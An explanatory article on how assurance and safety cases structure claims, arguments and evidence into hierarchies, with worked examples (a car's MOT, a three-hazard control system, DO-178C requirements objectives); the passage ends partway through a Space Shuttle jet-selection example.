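# Layered argument in assurance cases: how claims form a hierarchy and why it matters

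## What an assurance case is and how its claims form a tree

An assurance case is a document that argues, from evidence, that a system has some property people will rely on. The property is usually safety, and the document is then called a safety case, but it can also be security or reliability. Safety cases were already required for military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear plants when Bloomfield and Bishop published *Safety and Assurance Cases* in 2010.

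An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a short guide from the British consultancy where Bloomfield and Bishop worked, gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example. Evidence is something concrete, such as a test report or a reliability analysis. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to accept the claim.

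Stroud (2026) gave a small example in the talk *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* on 6 May 2026, asking "Is my car roadworthy?" and showing the car's MOT certificates. The MOT is the periodic inspection that older cars in the UK must pass. The car had passed on 14 April, with two advisory notes: a nail in a front tyre and a cracked rear lamp unit.

The MOT certificate alone does not show that the car is roadworthy. The British government's *Car parts checked at an MOT* (2015) lists brakes, tyres, steering and lights, but the test does not cover the condition of the engine, clutch or gearbox. According to *The MOT certificate*, a page on the Northern Irish government's website nidirect, a pass confirms that the vehicle met the minimum legal standards when it was tested, not that it will stay roadworthy until the certificate expires. So anyone who argues from "it passed on 14 April"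 to "it is roadworthy on 6 May" has to supply the reasoning that connects the two. They also have to define "roadworthy". If it includes having an engine that won't cut out on the motorway, they need other evidence for that part of the claim.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Pouring Your First Cup of TEA* adapts a point from Tim Kelly, whose doctoral thesis at the University of York shaped much of the field, that argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without argument is unexplained. A certificate presented without an argument, for example, is unexplained evidence.

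### The smallest hierarchy

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, draws about the smallest case that has any levels in it. John Rushby is a computer scientist at SRI International, a Californian research institute, and the report grew out of work for NASA on aircraft software. In the drawing, a top claim C rests on one item of evidence, E1, and one subclaim, SC1. The subclaim rests in turn on two more items of evidence, E2 and E3. With the car filled in, it looks like this:

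```
C    The car meets the legal minimum standards on 6 May
├── E1   MOT certificate of 14 April
└── SC1  The car is in no worse condition than on 14 April
    ├── E2   Garage invoice for work since the test
    └── E3   Notes from a check of brakes, tyres and lights on 6 May
```

(The certificate is Stroud's. The invoice and the check are inventions.)

There are two argument steps here. The lower step goes from the invoice and the check to SC1. The upper step goes from the certificate and SC1 to C, and the reason behind it is easy to state: a car that met the standards in April, and has not got worse since, still meets them. Every argument step has these parts, namely some premises, a conclusion, and a reason why the premises suffice. Rushby gives all steps the same logical form:

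p1 AND p2 AND … AND pn IMPLIES c

For the car, that means:

E2 AND E3 IMPLIES SC1

E1 AND SC1 IMPLIES C

(Here "E2" stands for the statement that the invoice exists and records the work, because an invoice itself isn't true or false.) SC1 is both the conclusion of the lower step and a premise of the upper one. Only this dual role connects the claims in a hierarchy, and it recurs hundreds of times in large cases.

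One could leave out the intermediate claims and write E1 AND E2 AND E3 IMPLIES C, keeping the same evidence and conclusion. But a reader of this short version can no longer tell why the garage invoice is included, or which part of the reasoning is weakened if the invoice turns out to be for a different car.

The premises in each step are joined only by AND. Rushby also considers OR and NOT, but neither fits an assurance case. Whoever writes a case expects to establish every premise, so they would not include "p2 or p3, we don't know which". Nor would they include "not p4", since the falsity of p4 is not itself a piece of evidence. Because a step needs all its premises, it is only as good as the weakest one. If nobody did the check on 6 May, SC1 loses its support and so does C, even though the car may be fine.

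Safety engineers sometimes want something closer to OR. Bloomfield and Bishop describe cases with several "legs", separate lines of argument that use different evidence for the same claim, much as an aircraft has backup systems. The AND form does not capture that one leg might still support the claim if another fails.

The upper step in the car example is mixed because it rests on both a piece of evidence and a subclaim. Rushby prefers to separate the two, which here means adding the subclaim "The car met the legal minimum standards on 14 April" between the certificate and C. The certificate now supports that subclaim, and C rests only on two subclaims. A step that rests only on subclaims is a reasoning step, and one that rests only on evidence is an evidential step. For the evidential step, a reviewer has to judge whether an inspector's certificate is good enough grounds for believing that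 the car met the standards. For the reasoning step, the reviewer has to judge whether C follows from the two subclaims, which requires no knowledge of car inspections.

Steps also differ in strength. In a deductive step, true premises guarantee that the claim is true. If the car has only four wheels and each one has a legal tyre, then all its wheels have legal tyres. In an inductive step, true premises strongly suggest the claim but don't guarantee it. For example, someone can check the brakes carefully and still miss a fault.

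Sources differ on whether an assurance argument must be deductive. Stroud's slides reproduce definitions from an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, under which an argument is valid only if the truth of its premises implies the truth of its conclusion. Read literally, this requires deduction throughout. Rushby reports that the developers of early structured cases did not expect this, because nobody can test every path through a program of even moderate size. The main dispute over Assurance 2.0, a stricter method that Rushby later developed with Bloomfield, is whether at least the steps between claims should be deductive.

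### Diagrams, and when a tree is not a tree

Most published assurance cases are diagrams in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) came from Adelard. The two notations differ more in vocabulary than in ideas. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) lists both among the most widely used.

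| Role in the argument | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or subclaim | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| Why the step works | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| Evidence | Solution (circle) | Evidence (rectangle) |

A rectangle holds a claim in GSN but evidence in CAE, which can confuse anyone who moves between the two. The arrows also run in opposite directions, pointing down from a claim to its support in GSN and up from the support to the claim in CAE. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineers' association, defines a few more GSN symbols. An oval marked A holds an assumption, which the author states without support. An oval marked J holds a justification, a note on why a claim or strategy is acceptable. Context boxes define the scope of a claim or point to a document that does. A solid arrowhead means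 support, a hollow one means context, and a hollow diamond under a claim means the author has deliberately left it undeveloped.

The node that explains a step is optional in both notations. Adelard's guide allows authors to leave it out when the approach is straightforward or the audience already understands it, and Rushby notes that GSN diagrams often connect goals directly to subgoals without a strategy. This is convenient, but a diagram can then show a claim supported by three others without explaining why those three are enough.

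People in the field call the structure of claims a "tree", which is accurate enough for most purposes. In a true tree, every node below the top has exactly one parent, but in a real case one item of evidence may support two claims. Suppose a larger case for the car had separate subclaims for the brakes and the tyres. The same MOT certificate would support both, and if the inspector was careless, both would lose that support. To keep the structure a tree, an author would have to draw the certificate twice, and a reader could easily mistake the two copies for independent evidence.

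GSN therefore allows an element to have several parents, but no goal may support itself, directly or through others. SCSC defines a GSN structure as a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows along which no path leads back to its starting point. Without this restriction, one could argue that the garage is reliable because its certificates are accurate, and that the certificates are accurate because the garage is reliable.

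The ban on loops matters much more than whether the graph is strictly a tree. A graph without loops still has levels, with every item of evidence at level zero and each claim one level above the highest thing it rests on. This numbering still works when claims share evidence, but it fails if there is a loop, because each claim in the loop would have to be above itself.

Recent papers still differ over whether to describe an assurance case as a tree or a graph. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) models a GSN case as a "rooted tree". *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) links CAE with trees and GSN with graphs. That division is too simple, since Rushby points out that a CAE argument need not be a tree either. The same paper includes cycles among the things that checking software has to handle,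 so presumably people do draw them, regardless of the standard's rules.

### From narrative to structure

The first safety cases had none of this structure. Britain's nuclear industry began writing them in the 1950s, after the 1957 accident at the Windscale plant, and legislation introduced in 1965 made them compulsory. According to Rushby, the core of these early cases was a narrative that described the design and explained why it was chosen.

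In the late 1970s the UK was considering a move from its own gas-cooled reactors to an American pressurised water design, in which computers handled more of the work, including emergency shutdown. The engineers on the safety case realised that they had no good way to account for a computer system in it. They therefore required an explicit argument for how the evidence met the safety goals, and called the result a structured safety case. Bloomfield and Bishop trace Adelard's method to the public inquiry into one of these reactors, Sizewell B. They add that the method resembles the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 scheme, in which a "warrant" links evidence to a claim, although they developed theirs somewhat independently.

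Even when a safety case was required to contain an argument, the argument could be hard to find. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid described this problem in *Safety Case Development* (1995), drawing on what they had seen in the aerospace, car, nuclear and rail industries. A safety case was normally one long linear document that summarised and linked many others. To follow the reasoning, the York researchers invariably had to annotate the text and add their own cross-references. They often found a convincing argument in the end, "but the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader." Some of the reasoning was missing from the documents because the assumptions behind design decisions were known only to a few key engineers.

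This is testimony from experienced readers, not backed by a count of cases, and they were promoting an early version of GSN and a software tool for it as a remedy. They did not think most safety cases were flawed; in their experience, skilled engineers normally produced sound ones. The problems they listed were largely about the cost of checking a case and keeping it up to date as the system changed. They expected a hierarchy of goals to let an assessor who doubted one low-level result see what else depended on it. They were arguing that structure makes cases easier to read and maintain, and did not show that structured cases lead to safer systems.

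Over the 1990s, "structured" came to mean that the argument itself must have a visible structure, and the official definitions changed to match. Adelard's 1998 manual still called a safety case "a documented body of evidence", though the evidence had to add up to a valid argument that would persuade people. A later British defence standard defined it instead as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence".

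### Two differences from standards

The older and still common alternative to an assurance case is to follow a standard. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, and a developer who meets them has done most of what approval requires. Rushby sees two differences between the two approaches.

An assurance case should make its argument explicit. Standards generally specify the evidence but leave the claims and the argument unstated, so readers have to guess what argument the committee had in mind. In practice, assurance cases have not always made their arguments explicit either. Bloomfield and Bishop wrote in 2010 that the breakdown of claims was normally very informal, and that "argumentation is seldom explicit", even in cases that used assurance case notations.

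The other difference is that a case is layered. Because each step's conclusion supports the step above it, the claims fall into levels, and a reader can tell what rests on what. Rushby anticipates the objection that evidence under a standard can also form a hierarchy if it is sorted by artefact, meaning any product of development, such as a requirements document, a design or a piece of code. For example, grouping evidence about high-level requirements separately from evidence about low-level requirements produces something much like layers.

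Rushby replies that such groups are "seldom clean-cut", because a single item may concern both the high-level requirements and the performance of the hardware. It is also hard to establish a cleanly layered relationship between the groups without an explicit argument. Both problems arise if the car's owner files all the paperwork by part, with one folder each for brakes, tyres and lights. The MOT certificate would belong in every folder. Even if each document did fit into just one, the filing wouldn't show how the tyre folder bears on whether the car is fit to drive.

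The car example is too easy, however, because nobody designs a car as a series of documents that each refine the one before. Software developers do work that way, from system requirements down to code, and a standard built around that sequence might produce layers automatically. Rushby allows for exceptions by writing "seldom" and "hard". We therefore need to test whether evidence sorted by artefact can form real layers when nobody has written down the argument that connects them.

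## A control system with three hazards: building the tree from the top down

Before asking whether layers can exist without a written argument, it helps to see what they look like with one. The usual teaching example is an imaginary control system with three hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm. The diagram appears in Origin Consulting's *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011), the first edition of the standard that SCSC now publishes. Its claims and evidence look like this:

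```
G1  Control system is acceptably safe to operate
├── G2  Every identified hazard is either eliminated or sufficiently mitigated
│   ├── G4  Hazard H1 has been eliminated
│   │   └── Formal verification
│   ├── G5  Probability of H2 is below 1 in 1,000,000 per year
│   │   └── Fault tree analysis
│   └── G6  Probability of H3 is below 1 in 1,000 per year
│       └── Fault tree analysis (the same one)
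└── G3  Software has been developed to the SIL appropriate to the hazards
    ├── G7  Primary protection system developed to SIL 4
    │   └── Process evidence for SIL 4
    └── G8  Secondary protection system developed to SIL 2
        └── Process evidence for SIL 2
```

Formal verification proves mathematically that a design or program has some property. A fault tree starts from a hazard and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, which lets an analyst calculate how likely the hazard is. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade of rigour in development, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest).

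The original has a single circle for the fault tree analysis, with arrows from both G5 and G6. The full diagram has 22 boxes, and eight of them (six contexts, an assumption and a justification) sit beside the argument instead of in it.

### The six steps

Kelly's thesis set out six steps for drawing such a structure, and the current standard repeats them. SCSC demonstrates them on a factory press, but they work just as well on the control system.

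Step 1 is to state the goal, that the control system is acceptably safe to operate. Engineers tend to start from what they did instead. They might write "Interlocks fitted to machinery" at the top, when the real objective is to reduce the risk from some hazard. SCSC calls this "jumping ahead", and it leaves the case without an explanation of why the interlocks reduce the risk enough.

Step 2 is to record the basis of the goal. Two context boxes point to the definition of the control system and to its operating role, and every goal further down inherits them. "Acceptably safe" is deliberately left undefined because, in SCSC's view, the argument underneath defines it. In this example it comes to mean, among other things, that H2 happens less than once in a million years. Authors could therefore define safety as whatever they can support. The example has some protection against this, because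 another context box refers to tolerability targets in a separate document.

For step 3, the strategy, SCSC suggests that authors ask what reasons there are for the goal and what would convince a reader. For G2 the answer is to argue over each hazard in turn. SCSC compares a strategy to the note that a mathematician writes between two lines of working:

3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y

(divide both sides by y)

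3xy² + 2x²y + 5x = 17

The note explains the step but leaves out the condition that y must not be zero. If y is zero, both sides of the top line are zero, so it is true for every x, but the bottom line becomes 5x = 17. A reader could check that the division was done correctly and still accept a false conclusion.

Such conditions belong in step 4, which records the basis of the strategy. For an argument over hazards, this means saying where the list of hazards came from. In the example, the list came from a functional hazard analysis, a study of what happens when each function of a system fails. The diagram also contains assumption A1, "All hazards have been identified".

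In step 5 the author applies the strategy and writes one subgoal for each hazard. The limit for H2 is a thousand times stricter than the limit for H3, presumably because H2 would do more harm. Rushby's text version of the example adds a worst-case severity for each of these two hazards, so readers can see why the limits differ. The author then repeats the process from step 1 for each new subgoal, one level down.

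Step 6 is to attach evidence once a claim is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. One claim may reach this point while others on the same level still need to be broken down further. SCSC recommends citing the relevant section of a report rather than the whole document.

The evidence may turn out to be weaker than the claim. Suppose the fault tree only shows that H2 happens less than once in 100,000 years. The author has to weaken G5 to match, then recheck the claims above it. If the tolerability target for H2 was once in a million years, G2 is now false, and G1 is unsupported until the engineers improve the system or restrict its use. The claims about H1 and H3 need no rework unless they share the problem. A practical benefit of having levels is that the author knows which claims to revisit.

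### A fourth hazard

Suppose there is a fourth hazard, H4, that the hazard analysis missed and that has nothing to do with software. The proof about H1 is still correct, and the fault tree figures still hold. G2 is still true because it covers only *identified* hazards, and G3 is still true too. The control system is unsafe even though every goal and every item of evidence below the top claim is sound.

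In the notation of the car example:

G4 AND G5 AND G6 IMPLIES G2 (still holds)

G2 AND G3 IMPLIES G1 (fails)

The only false statement below G1 is assumption A1, which is drawn to one side. GSN assumptions need no support, so there is no evidence under A1 for a reviewer to fault.

Rushby's version handles this better. It drops the word "identified", so that G2 covers all hazards, and adds the premise that H1, H2 and H3 are the only ones. H4 makes this premise false, so G2 loses its support. Rushby also supports the premise with a description of the hazard analysis as evidence and an explanation of why the method should find every hazard. This can't guarantee a complete list, but it gives reviewers something to examine. SCSC does much the same in a later example in its standard, where "All relevant hazards are identified" is an ordinary goal that needs support.

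Even a complete list of hazards may not be enough. Rushby labels the step from the three hazards to G2 as deductive, then points out that the label is wrong because the step treats the hazards as independent and ignores combinations. If H2 and H3 are independent, the chance of both in the same year is below 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³, or one in a billion, but it could be nearly one in a million if a single power failure can cause both. The diagram also has no box for the harm they might do together. Rushby thinks calling a step deductive at least obliges reviewers to look for such gaps.

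The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* warns that omissions are harder to find than flaws in what is on the page, and that a poorly applied diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour. SCSC recommends that reviewers first make sure they understand the argument, then check its form, then check that it explains enough, and only then criticise its substance. Software can help to check the form, for instance by finding loops or unsupported claims. The three-hazard diagram would pass these checks, and only someone who knows about control systems could notice that H4 is missing.

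### The detached software branch

Rushby does not find the example persuasive even without a fourth hazard. Of the two claims under G1, G2 is about hazards and G3 is about a method of development, and nothing in the diagram connects them. If software can cause H2, for example, its SIL should matter to the claim about H2, but the SIL appears only in the G3 branch.

Rushby's guess is that H2 and H3 involve subsystems containing software, and that the fault tree includes assumed failure rates for it. Developing the software to a high SIL is then a reason to trust those rates. The revised case moves the SIL claims to where they are needed:

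```
Control system is acceptably safe to operate
├── H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards, with stated worst cases
│   └── Hazard analysis
├── Hazard H1 has been eliminated
│   └── Formal verification
├── Probability of H2 is below 1 in 1,000,000 per year
│   ├── Fault tree analysis
│   └── Assumption: primary software developed to SIL 4
│       └── Process evidence for SIL 4
└── Probability of H3 is below 1 in 1,000 per year
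    ├── Fault tree analysis
    └── Assumption: secondary software developed to SIL 2
        └── Process evidence for SIL 2
```

This goes against Rushby's own preference for keeping evidence and subclaims in separate steps. The justification is that the SIL claims only establish how to interpret the fault tree. The revision might also be wrong about the system. If the software is a source of hazards rather than a protection against them, the case would need a different structure. The example doesn't contain enough information to determine which role the software plays.

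The original diagram had clear levels, and every claim below the top had a parent, but its software branch was in the wrong place. Even when an explicit argument has clear levels, someone has to check that each claim is relevant to the one above it.

### Ways to divide a claim

Hazards are only one basis for dividing a claim. The table shows four common ones, with invented subclaims for everything except the hazards.

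| Divide by | Subclaims for the control system | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | H1, H2 and H3 are each under control | There are no other hazards, and no combination is worse than the argument allows for |
| Component | The sensor, processor and shut-off valve are each safe | Safe parts, joined in this way, make a safe whole |
| Mode | The system is safe during start-up, normal running and shutdown | There are no other modes, and the changes between modes are safe too |
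| Requirement | The system meets each of its safety requirements | The requirements are correct and together are enough for safety |

The condition for components is the easiest to get wrong. Rushby points out that if no component of a program generates a runtime error, one may be able to conclude that the whole program generates none. But showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe doesn't show that the aeroplane is safe. The subclaims can also differ from the claim. For example, if a system has to respond within 10 milliseconds and its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2, the argument works only if whatever connects them takes no more than 1 millisecond.

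The condition for requirements has mattered in practice. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aeroplane incident to faulty software, but some to faulty requirements for systems that used software. In those incidents, the software could have met every requirement.

CAE has a standard place for conditions like these. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, studied the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard argument steps from them. There are five of these "blocks", and the control system could use all of them:

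- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, as in the table.
- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, for example by replacing "sufficiently mitigated" with a yearly probability.
- Substitution moves from a claim about one thing to a claim about an equivalent thing. Formal verification often needs this, because the proof is about a model and the claim is about the real system.
- Calculation derives one value from others, such as the probability of H2 from the failure rates of components.
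- Evidence incorporation attaches evidence to the claim that it directly supports.

Each block can have a side-claim next to its ordinary subclaims, stating the condition under which the step works. For the argument over hazards, the side-claim would be that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards and that their combinations cause no additional problem. For the substitution, it would be that the model matches the system in the ways that matter. The author has to support a side-claim like any other claim, and a reviewer who suspects a fourth hazard knows which statement to challenge.

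Authors can still leave the side-claims out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which uses CAE blocks, often omits them from its outlines for brevity, but notes that a real application would have to state and justify them. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes a stricter method called CASCADE, which adds a completeness claim to every strategy. Rushby was surprised that Adelard's own list of decompositions did not include hazards, one of the most common ways to divide a safety claim, though Adelard may have counted them under the system's environment.

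### Starting from a test report

Many projects have a lot of evidence before anyone asks for an assurance case. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes safety cases with hundreds of pages of fault trees or failure tables and little explanation of how they related to the safety objectives. For these projects, SCSC describes a bottom-up method. The writer starts with an item of evidence, states what it shows, and adds higher claims until they connect to one the case already needs.

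Suppose the control system has no fault tree for H3, only an old test report. The testers simulated 400 emergencies, and the secondary protection system shut everything down each time. The bottom claim simply describes this result: "The secondary protection system worked in all 400 tests." The next claim up is "The secondary protection system works reliably in an emergency", and the one above that is G6, the claim that H3 happens less than once in 1,000 years.

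The evidence does not support G6. Even if the tests were independent and resembled real emergencies, 400 successes show with 95% confidence only that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 130 emergencies. If there is one emergency a year and a failure leads to H3, the tests support a limit of about 1 in 130 per year. To support 1 in 1,000, the testers would have needed about 3,000 tests without a failure. Someone working from the top down could have calculated this before the testing began. The author with the old report has only 400 tests and is tempted to hide the shortfall with a vague word like "reliably".

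SCSC warns authors not to rush towards the top goal or give in to pressure to make evidence fit claims that it doesn't directly concern. It recommends the bottom-up method only for people with experience of GSN. Each time they add a higher claim, they should check whether the claims below cover it. For the test report, they might find that the tests used an earlier version of the software, or that H3 can also happen without any failure of the secondary protection system.

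Working up from reports also risks leaving out any hazard that no report covers. An author who works down from a list of hazards has to write a claim for each one, which makes missing evidence easy to see. Neither method finds a hazard that nobody has thought of. The Ministry of Defence accepts both, but tells new projects to draw the diagram early, so that it shows which evidence they still have to produce.

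### Two kinds of evidence for one claim

The factory press in Kelly's paper is a more concrete example of the bottom of a tree. *Combining Software Evidence*, a 2005 York paper by Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, also uses it. The top claim is that the logic of the press's control system is free of faults. One claim below it is that unintended closing of the press "can only occur as a result of component failure". Two items of evidence support this claim directly: the results of a fault tree for a hand trapped in the press because of a wrong command, and those of tests directed at the hazard.

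The fault tree results are lists of "cut sets", combinations of events that together can cause the accident. If every cut set includes a broken component, then according to the fault tree the press can't close unexpectedly while all its parts work. But a fault tree is a model, and the analyst may have left something out. Hazard-directed tests try to provoke the accident in the actual control system, though they can only cover a limited number of situations. Each kind of evidence therefore makes up for a weakness in the other.

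This works only if the two forms of evidence are reasonably independent. SCSC notes that sometimes both depend on the same flawed model. For instance, if the testers chose their tests by reading the fault tree, they would probably miss whatever the analyst missed. SCSC also warns that when several items support one claim, a reader may not be able to tell what each contributes, and it suggests adding a claim for each item. For the press, these could be "Every cut set includes a component failure" and "The press never closed unexpectedly in tests with working components".

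The exact wording of the claim also matters. In the diagram by Weaver and colleagues, the claim covers any unintended closing. Their text describes it as covering only closing after the "point of no return", the point in the stroke after which releasing the controls no longer stops the press. Evidence about closing after that point would not be enough to support the broader claim in the diagram.

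The claim also does not rule out an accident, because components fail. Another claim in the diagram is that the control system halts safely after any *single* component failure. Neither claim covers two failures at once. That may be acceptable when the top claim is only about the control logic, but a safety case for the whole press would have to deal with them.

### Leaps of faith and other structural errors

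SCSC lists several mistakes people make when drawing goal structures, based on experience with real ones. One is the "leap of faith", a gap in the argument too large for the reader to follow. In SCSC's press example, an author supports "Press is acceptably safe to operate" directly with the claim that a safety cage surrounds the drive belts. The cage is relevant, but a reader can't tell how it makes the whole press safe. The remedy is to add the missing steps, so that the argument goes through all the operating hazards, identifies one of them as the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands, and then presents the cage as protection against it.

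Leaps also happen between claims and evidence. SCSC gives the example of a requirement for "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection, supported only by a reference to the plant design. The design may well satisfy the requirement, but the reader has to work out how. But more levels are not always better. SCSC says there is no right number, and it advises against writing a separate claim for every test when "unit test results" would do.

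Other errors come from putting something in the wrong kind of box. An author may attach a fault tree to a claim about failure rates as context, when it is evidence for the claim. Or a strategy may contain part of the argument. Under SCSC's rule, deleting every strategy should not affect the logic. If the strategy for the control system read "Argument over each hazard, since no two can occur together", it would break this rule, because the second half is a claim that nothing in the diagram supports.

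The three-hazard example comes close to the same mistake. Its justification box reads "SIL apportionment is correct and complete", which is a claim that could be false, and no evidence is given for it. SCSC acknowledges that a reader could reasonably ask whether SIL 4 and SIL 2 are the right levels for the two protection systems, and that the developers might then have to justify the choice.

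## Seven objectives for aviation software: why grouping by artefact does not give layers

The control system case began with a claim and worked down to evidence. Developers who follow DO-178C begin with a list of objectives their evidence must meet, grouped by the document or product each one concerns, with no written argument connecting them. If grouping by artefact can produce layers on its own, it should do so here. According to an article in ACM Queue, aircraft software requirements start with the whole airframe and descend through systems, replaceable units and software items to the high-level and then low-level requirements for each item.

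Rushby doubts that such a sequence is enough to divide the evidence into clean layers, because the groups overlap and are hard to relate to one another without an explicit argument. For example, one item in Section 6.3.1 of DO-178C concerns both hardware and high-level requirements. Most of the support for this view comes from Rushby's attempt to turn that section into an argument.

### Seven objectives and no stated claim

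Section 6.3.1 covers reviews of the high-level requirements, the top-level specification of a piece of software. Aircraft engineers first analyse the hazards and settle the system requirements, which state what each function must do for the aircraft to be safe. Software developers then turn the system requirements allocated to software into high-level requirements. George Romanski, who runs a certification company, explains in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* that these express "the intended behavior of the software at its boundaries to the system".

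The table lists the seven objectives, with SR for system requirements and HLR for high-level requirements.

| Objective | What the evidence must accomplish | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| HLR comply with SR | The software's functions are defined, and the HLR satisfy the system's functional, performance and safety requirements | HLR, SR |
| HLR are accurate and consistent | Each requirement is accurate, unambiguous and detailed enough, and none conflicts with another | HLR |
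| HLR are compatible with target computer | Nothing conflicts with the features of the computer, especially response times and input/output hardware | HLR, target computer |
| HLR are verifiable | Someone can verify each requirement | HLR |
| HLR conform to standards | The developers followed the Software Requirements Standards and justified any deviations | HLR, those standards |
| HLR are traceable to SR | The requirements allocated to software were developed into the HLR | HLR, SR |
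| Algorithms are accurate | The proposed algorithms are accurate and behave properly, especially at discontinuities | HLR |

An objective seldom prescribes a particular kind of evidence, so Rushby treats each one as a subclaim.

The right-hand column shows a problem with the grouping. All seven objectives are about one artefact, the high-level requirements, but a reviewer who had only that document could check just three of them. The other four need a second document or knowledge of the target computer.

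DO-178C contains no statement of what the seven objectives are jointly supposed to establish. Rushby works it out from an earlier section on the purpose of software verification, which lists six attributes to verify. Only one of these mentions both sets of requirements: the developers should have turned the system requirements into high-level requirements that satisfy them. Another, about the finished program, mentions confidence in "the absence of unintended functionality". From these two, Rushby reconstructs the claim that the high-level requirements correctly represent the system requirements. The claim has two parts:

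- (i) The high-level requirements correctly specify everything that the system requirements call for.
- (ii) They don't specify any functionality that the system requirements do not call for.

An invented warning system shows why both parts are needed:

```
SR1   Sound a horn when the aircraft is below 800 feet with the landing gear up
SR2   Let the crew silence the horn

HLR1  Sound the horn within half a second when measured height is
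      below 800 feet and any gear sensor reads "up"            (from SR1)
HLR2  Silence the horn when a pilot presses the button         (from SR2)
HLR3  Switch on the landing lights whenever the horn sounds    (from nothing)
```

Part (i) holds because the crew gets everything that SR1 and SR2 require. Part (ii) fails because nobody asked for HLR3 or considered whether lights coming on by themselves at 800 feet could cause trouble.

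Two of the seven objectives seem to match the two parts. Compliance matches part (i) and traceability matches part (ii), which gives Rushby a first argument step:

HLR comply with SR AND HLR are traceable to SR IMPLIES HLR correctly represent SR

Rushby labels the step inductive at this point, because it isn't yet clear whether the two subclaims are enough.

### Which way does the tracing go?

The traceability objective can be read in two ways. Its title, "HLR are traceable to SR", suggests that a reviewer should start from each high-level requirement and look for its source. This would expose HLR3, which has none. But the description is about whether the system requirements "were developed into the HLR". A reviewer who follows it starts from SR1 and finds HLR1, then starts from SR2 and finds HLR2, and stops without reaching HLR3. On this reading, the objective largely repeats the compliance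 objective, and none of the seven objectives supports part (ii).

The committee may well have wanted tracing in both directions. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes the standard as mandating "bi-directional requirements traceability", and a developer who traced both ways would notice HLR3. In that case, the flaw is in the wording of one objective, not in how people build aircraft software. But the flaw is in the 2011 text, even though the committee had revised the standard partly to clear up such problems. The chapter on changes in *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) has sections on unclear descriptions, inconsistent terminology and "hidden objectives".

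Rushby leaves the ambiguity unresolved, since the exercise is only an illustration, but notes that merely trying to write an argument revealed it. This is one finding by one expert, so it is little evidence of how often such an attempt would reveal a problem. Someone who ticks off the objectives one at a time has no particular reason to compare the title with the description, because both are about tracing. The direction of tracing matters only when someone asks which part of the claim the objective supports, as they must when writing an argument.

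A high-level requirement can also legitimately have no source. Suppose the developers of the horn notice that neither SR1 nor SR2 covers a failed height sensor. They have to report the gap to the systems engineers, who decide whether to add a system requirement. DO-178C calls such additions "derived requirements", a name Rushby finds peculiar because nobody derived them from the level above. A full case would therefore need another branch arguing that developers reliably notice and report such gaps. Rushby omits this branch from the example, along with the clause about derived requirements in the compliance objective.

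### Objectives that only add confidence

Rushby first treats four of the five remaining objectives as confidence claims: accuracy and consistency, verifiability, accurate algorithms, and conformity to standards. Such claims give people more reason to trust the argument or its evidence, but don't invalidate the conclusion if they are false.

Verifiability fits this description well. If HLR1 required the horn to sound "promptly", nobody could say how long a delay would fail a test, and a reviewer would find it harder to judge whether HLR1 satisfied SR1. The requirement might still be satisfactory. Conformity to standards is similar, because developers can depart from the house style and still write the right requirements.

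The other two fit less well. Suppose the developers add a requirement that the horn stay silent below 200 feet. This contradicts HLR1 whenever the gear is up at 150 feet, and no program can satisfy both. A contradictory set of requirements could hardly represent SR1 correctly, so consistency seems more like a condition for the claim to be true than a source of extra confidence in it. Accuracy of the algorithms raises the same doubt. The objective singles out discontinuities, where a tiny change in the input makes the output jump, and there is one at 800 feet. If the height reading flickers between 799 and 801, the horn will stutter, and whether this violates SR1 depends on how strictly one reads it.

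Rushby intended this first version to be unsatisfactory in retrospect, and uses it mainly to introduce the parts of an argument. But labelling a subclaim as "confidence" matters, because the author can then leave the case unchanged if the subclaim turns out to be false, whereas a false premise would force them to fix the case.

### Jet Select

The seventh objective, compatibility with the target computer, looks out of place because the details of the computer matter mostly later in development, when programmers design the architecture and write code. Rushby uses a story from the Space Shuttle to explain why anyone would check compatibility so early.

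In the 1990s, Rushby worked on a project that tried out formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software) on proposed changes to the Shuttle's flight software. One function, Jet Select, took the desired turn as a vector and chose which three of the Shuttle's small control jets to fire to produce it.

The existing algorithm, "max dot product", took the three jets whose individual thrust vectors had the largest dot products with the desired vector. The dot product measures how much of a jet's push is in the desired direction. In a flat, invented example, suppose the desired vector points east:

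| Jet | Push east | Push north |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 |
| B | 3 | −8 |
| C, D and E | 2 each | 0 |

Max dot product chooses A and B, which have the largest eastward push, and one of the others. A and B then spend most of their fuel pushing against each other, and the combined push of 8 east and 1 north is still slightly off course. The algorithm's known disadvantage was that it sometimes chose jets that nearly opposed each other.

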